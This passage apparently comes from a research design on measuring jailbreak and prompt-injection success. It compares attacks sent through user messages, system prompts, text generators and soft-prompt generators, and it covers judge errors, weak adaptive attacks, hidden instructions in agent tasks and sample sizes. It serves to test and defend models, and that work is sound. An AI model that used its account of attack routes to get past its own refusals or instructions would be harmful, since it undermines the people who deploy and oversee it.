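Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of successful attacks on both routes, but wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes on the text route and 12% on the soft-prompt route. If the true success rates were 20% and 15%, the measured rates would be about 21% and 24%, so the soft-prompt route would look easier to attack even though it is harder.

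Repeated tries make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its mistakes are independent, 100 failed tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A real attack that works 1% of the time has the same chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

People should therefore check a sample of answers from every arm without knowing which arm each came from. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 decisions by a judge that determines whether each step of a task is complete. When the judge marked a step complete, the reviewers agreed 99% of the time, and the judge identified 94% of the steps they considered complete. A similar check for each route would let researchers estimate T and F and correct the reported rates. The judge that determines the final result should also differ from any judge that guided the search.

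### Misleading results

A low success rate on a generator may just mean that nobody attacked it well. Researchers have worked on text jailbreaks for years, but hardly anyone has tried to attack a personal soft-prompt generator. In the Progent test, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, even though an attacker who knows the defence could have used the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack's disguise made the agent less likely to obey, and acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

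One safeguard is to report the best result from all the attacks tried in each arm of the experiment. Another is to test the attack on a generator with a known weakness. For example, the researchers could make the text generator copy its input unchanged, which should make it as easy to attack as pasted text. If an attack still fails, it is too weak to show that the normal generator is safe. It also helps to give each route equal time for developing attacks, although a new route may need more time before its attacks are as good.

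A generator can also look safe because it makes the model less capable. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks, and an agent that completes less may also carry out fewer of the attacker's instructions. Soft prompts could have the same effect by making answers incoherent. The researchers should set a minimum standard for performance on ordinary tasks in advance and exclude generators that fall below it.

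If attacks almost always fail or almost always succeed, the results can't show which route is easier to attack. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the attack succeeded 0% of the time even without Progent, because the small model read the hidden instruction but only answered the user's question. Before running the full experiment, the researchers should check that the user-message attack succeeds on a moderate share of goals.

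Outside researchers will mostly test small open models, because free vectors and white-box attacks require access to the weights. AISI found that open models are much faster to attack than well-defended closed ones, partly because users can remove the additional filters. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Researchers therefore can't assume that a larger model will resist better or show the same gap between routes. They could test several sizes from one family, and test the user message, pasted text and text generator on closed models through their normal interfaces. Only the developers could run the soft-prompt tests on closed models.

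### Which outcomes would support each view

The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference between the routes has to be to matter. The table applies when the attacks are adapted to their targets and have equal total budgets, the attacker has not seen the goals used in the test, and the system still performs acceptably in ordinary use.

| Outcome | What it would support |
|---|---|
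| The generators break few goals that a user-message attack with the same total budget doesn't | Generated prompts add little new risk |
| Identical text works better in the system prompt than in the user message, and the text generator preserves most of the gain | User content gains authority in a system prompt |
| The soft generator reaches the same success rate at lower cost than the text generator and the user message | Soft prompts are easier to attack, even by typing |
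| Free vectors succeed but the soft generator rarely does | Soft prompts are vulnerable, but typed text gives little control over them |
| Random vectors or benign users' prompts weaken refusals about as much as the attacker's text | The generator is unsafe without an attacker, so filtering out malicious input would not be enough |

Several of these outcomes can occur together. For example, pasted text might be very effective while the text generator removes most of the advantage, which would support both the concern about authority and the argument that rewriting protects the model.

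Finding no difference is only weak evidence that two routes are equally risky. If both had a success rate of 20% on 300 separate goals each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 6 percentage points in either direction. A company that considers a 3-point increase unacceptable would need about four times as many goals to rule it out. It could use fewer if it tested the same goals on both routes and attacks through each tended to succeed on the same ones.
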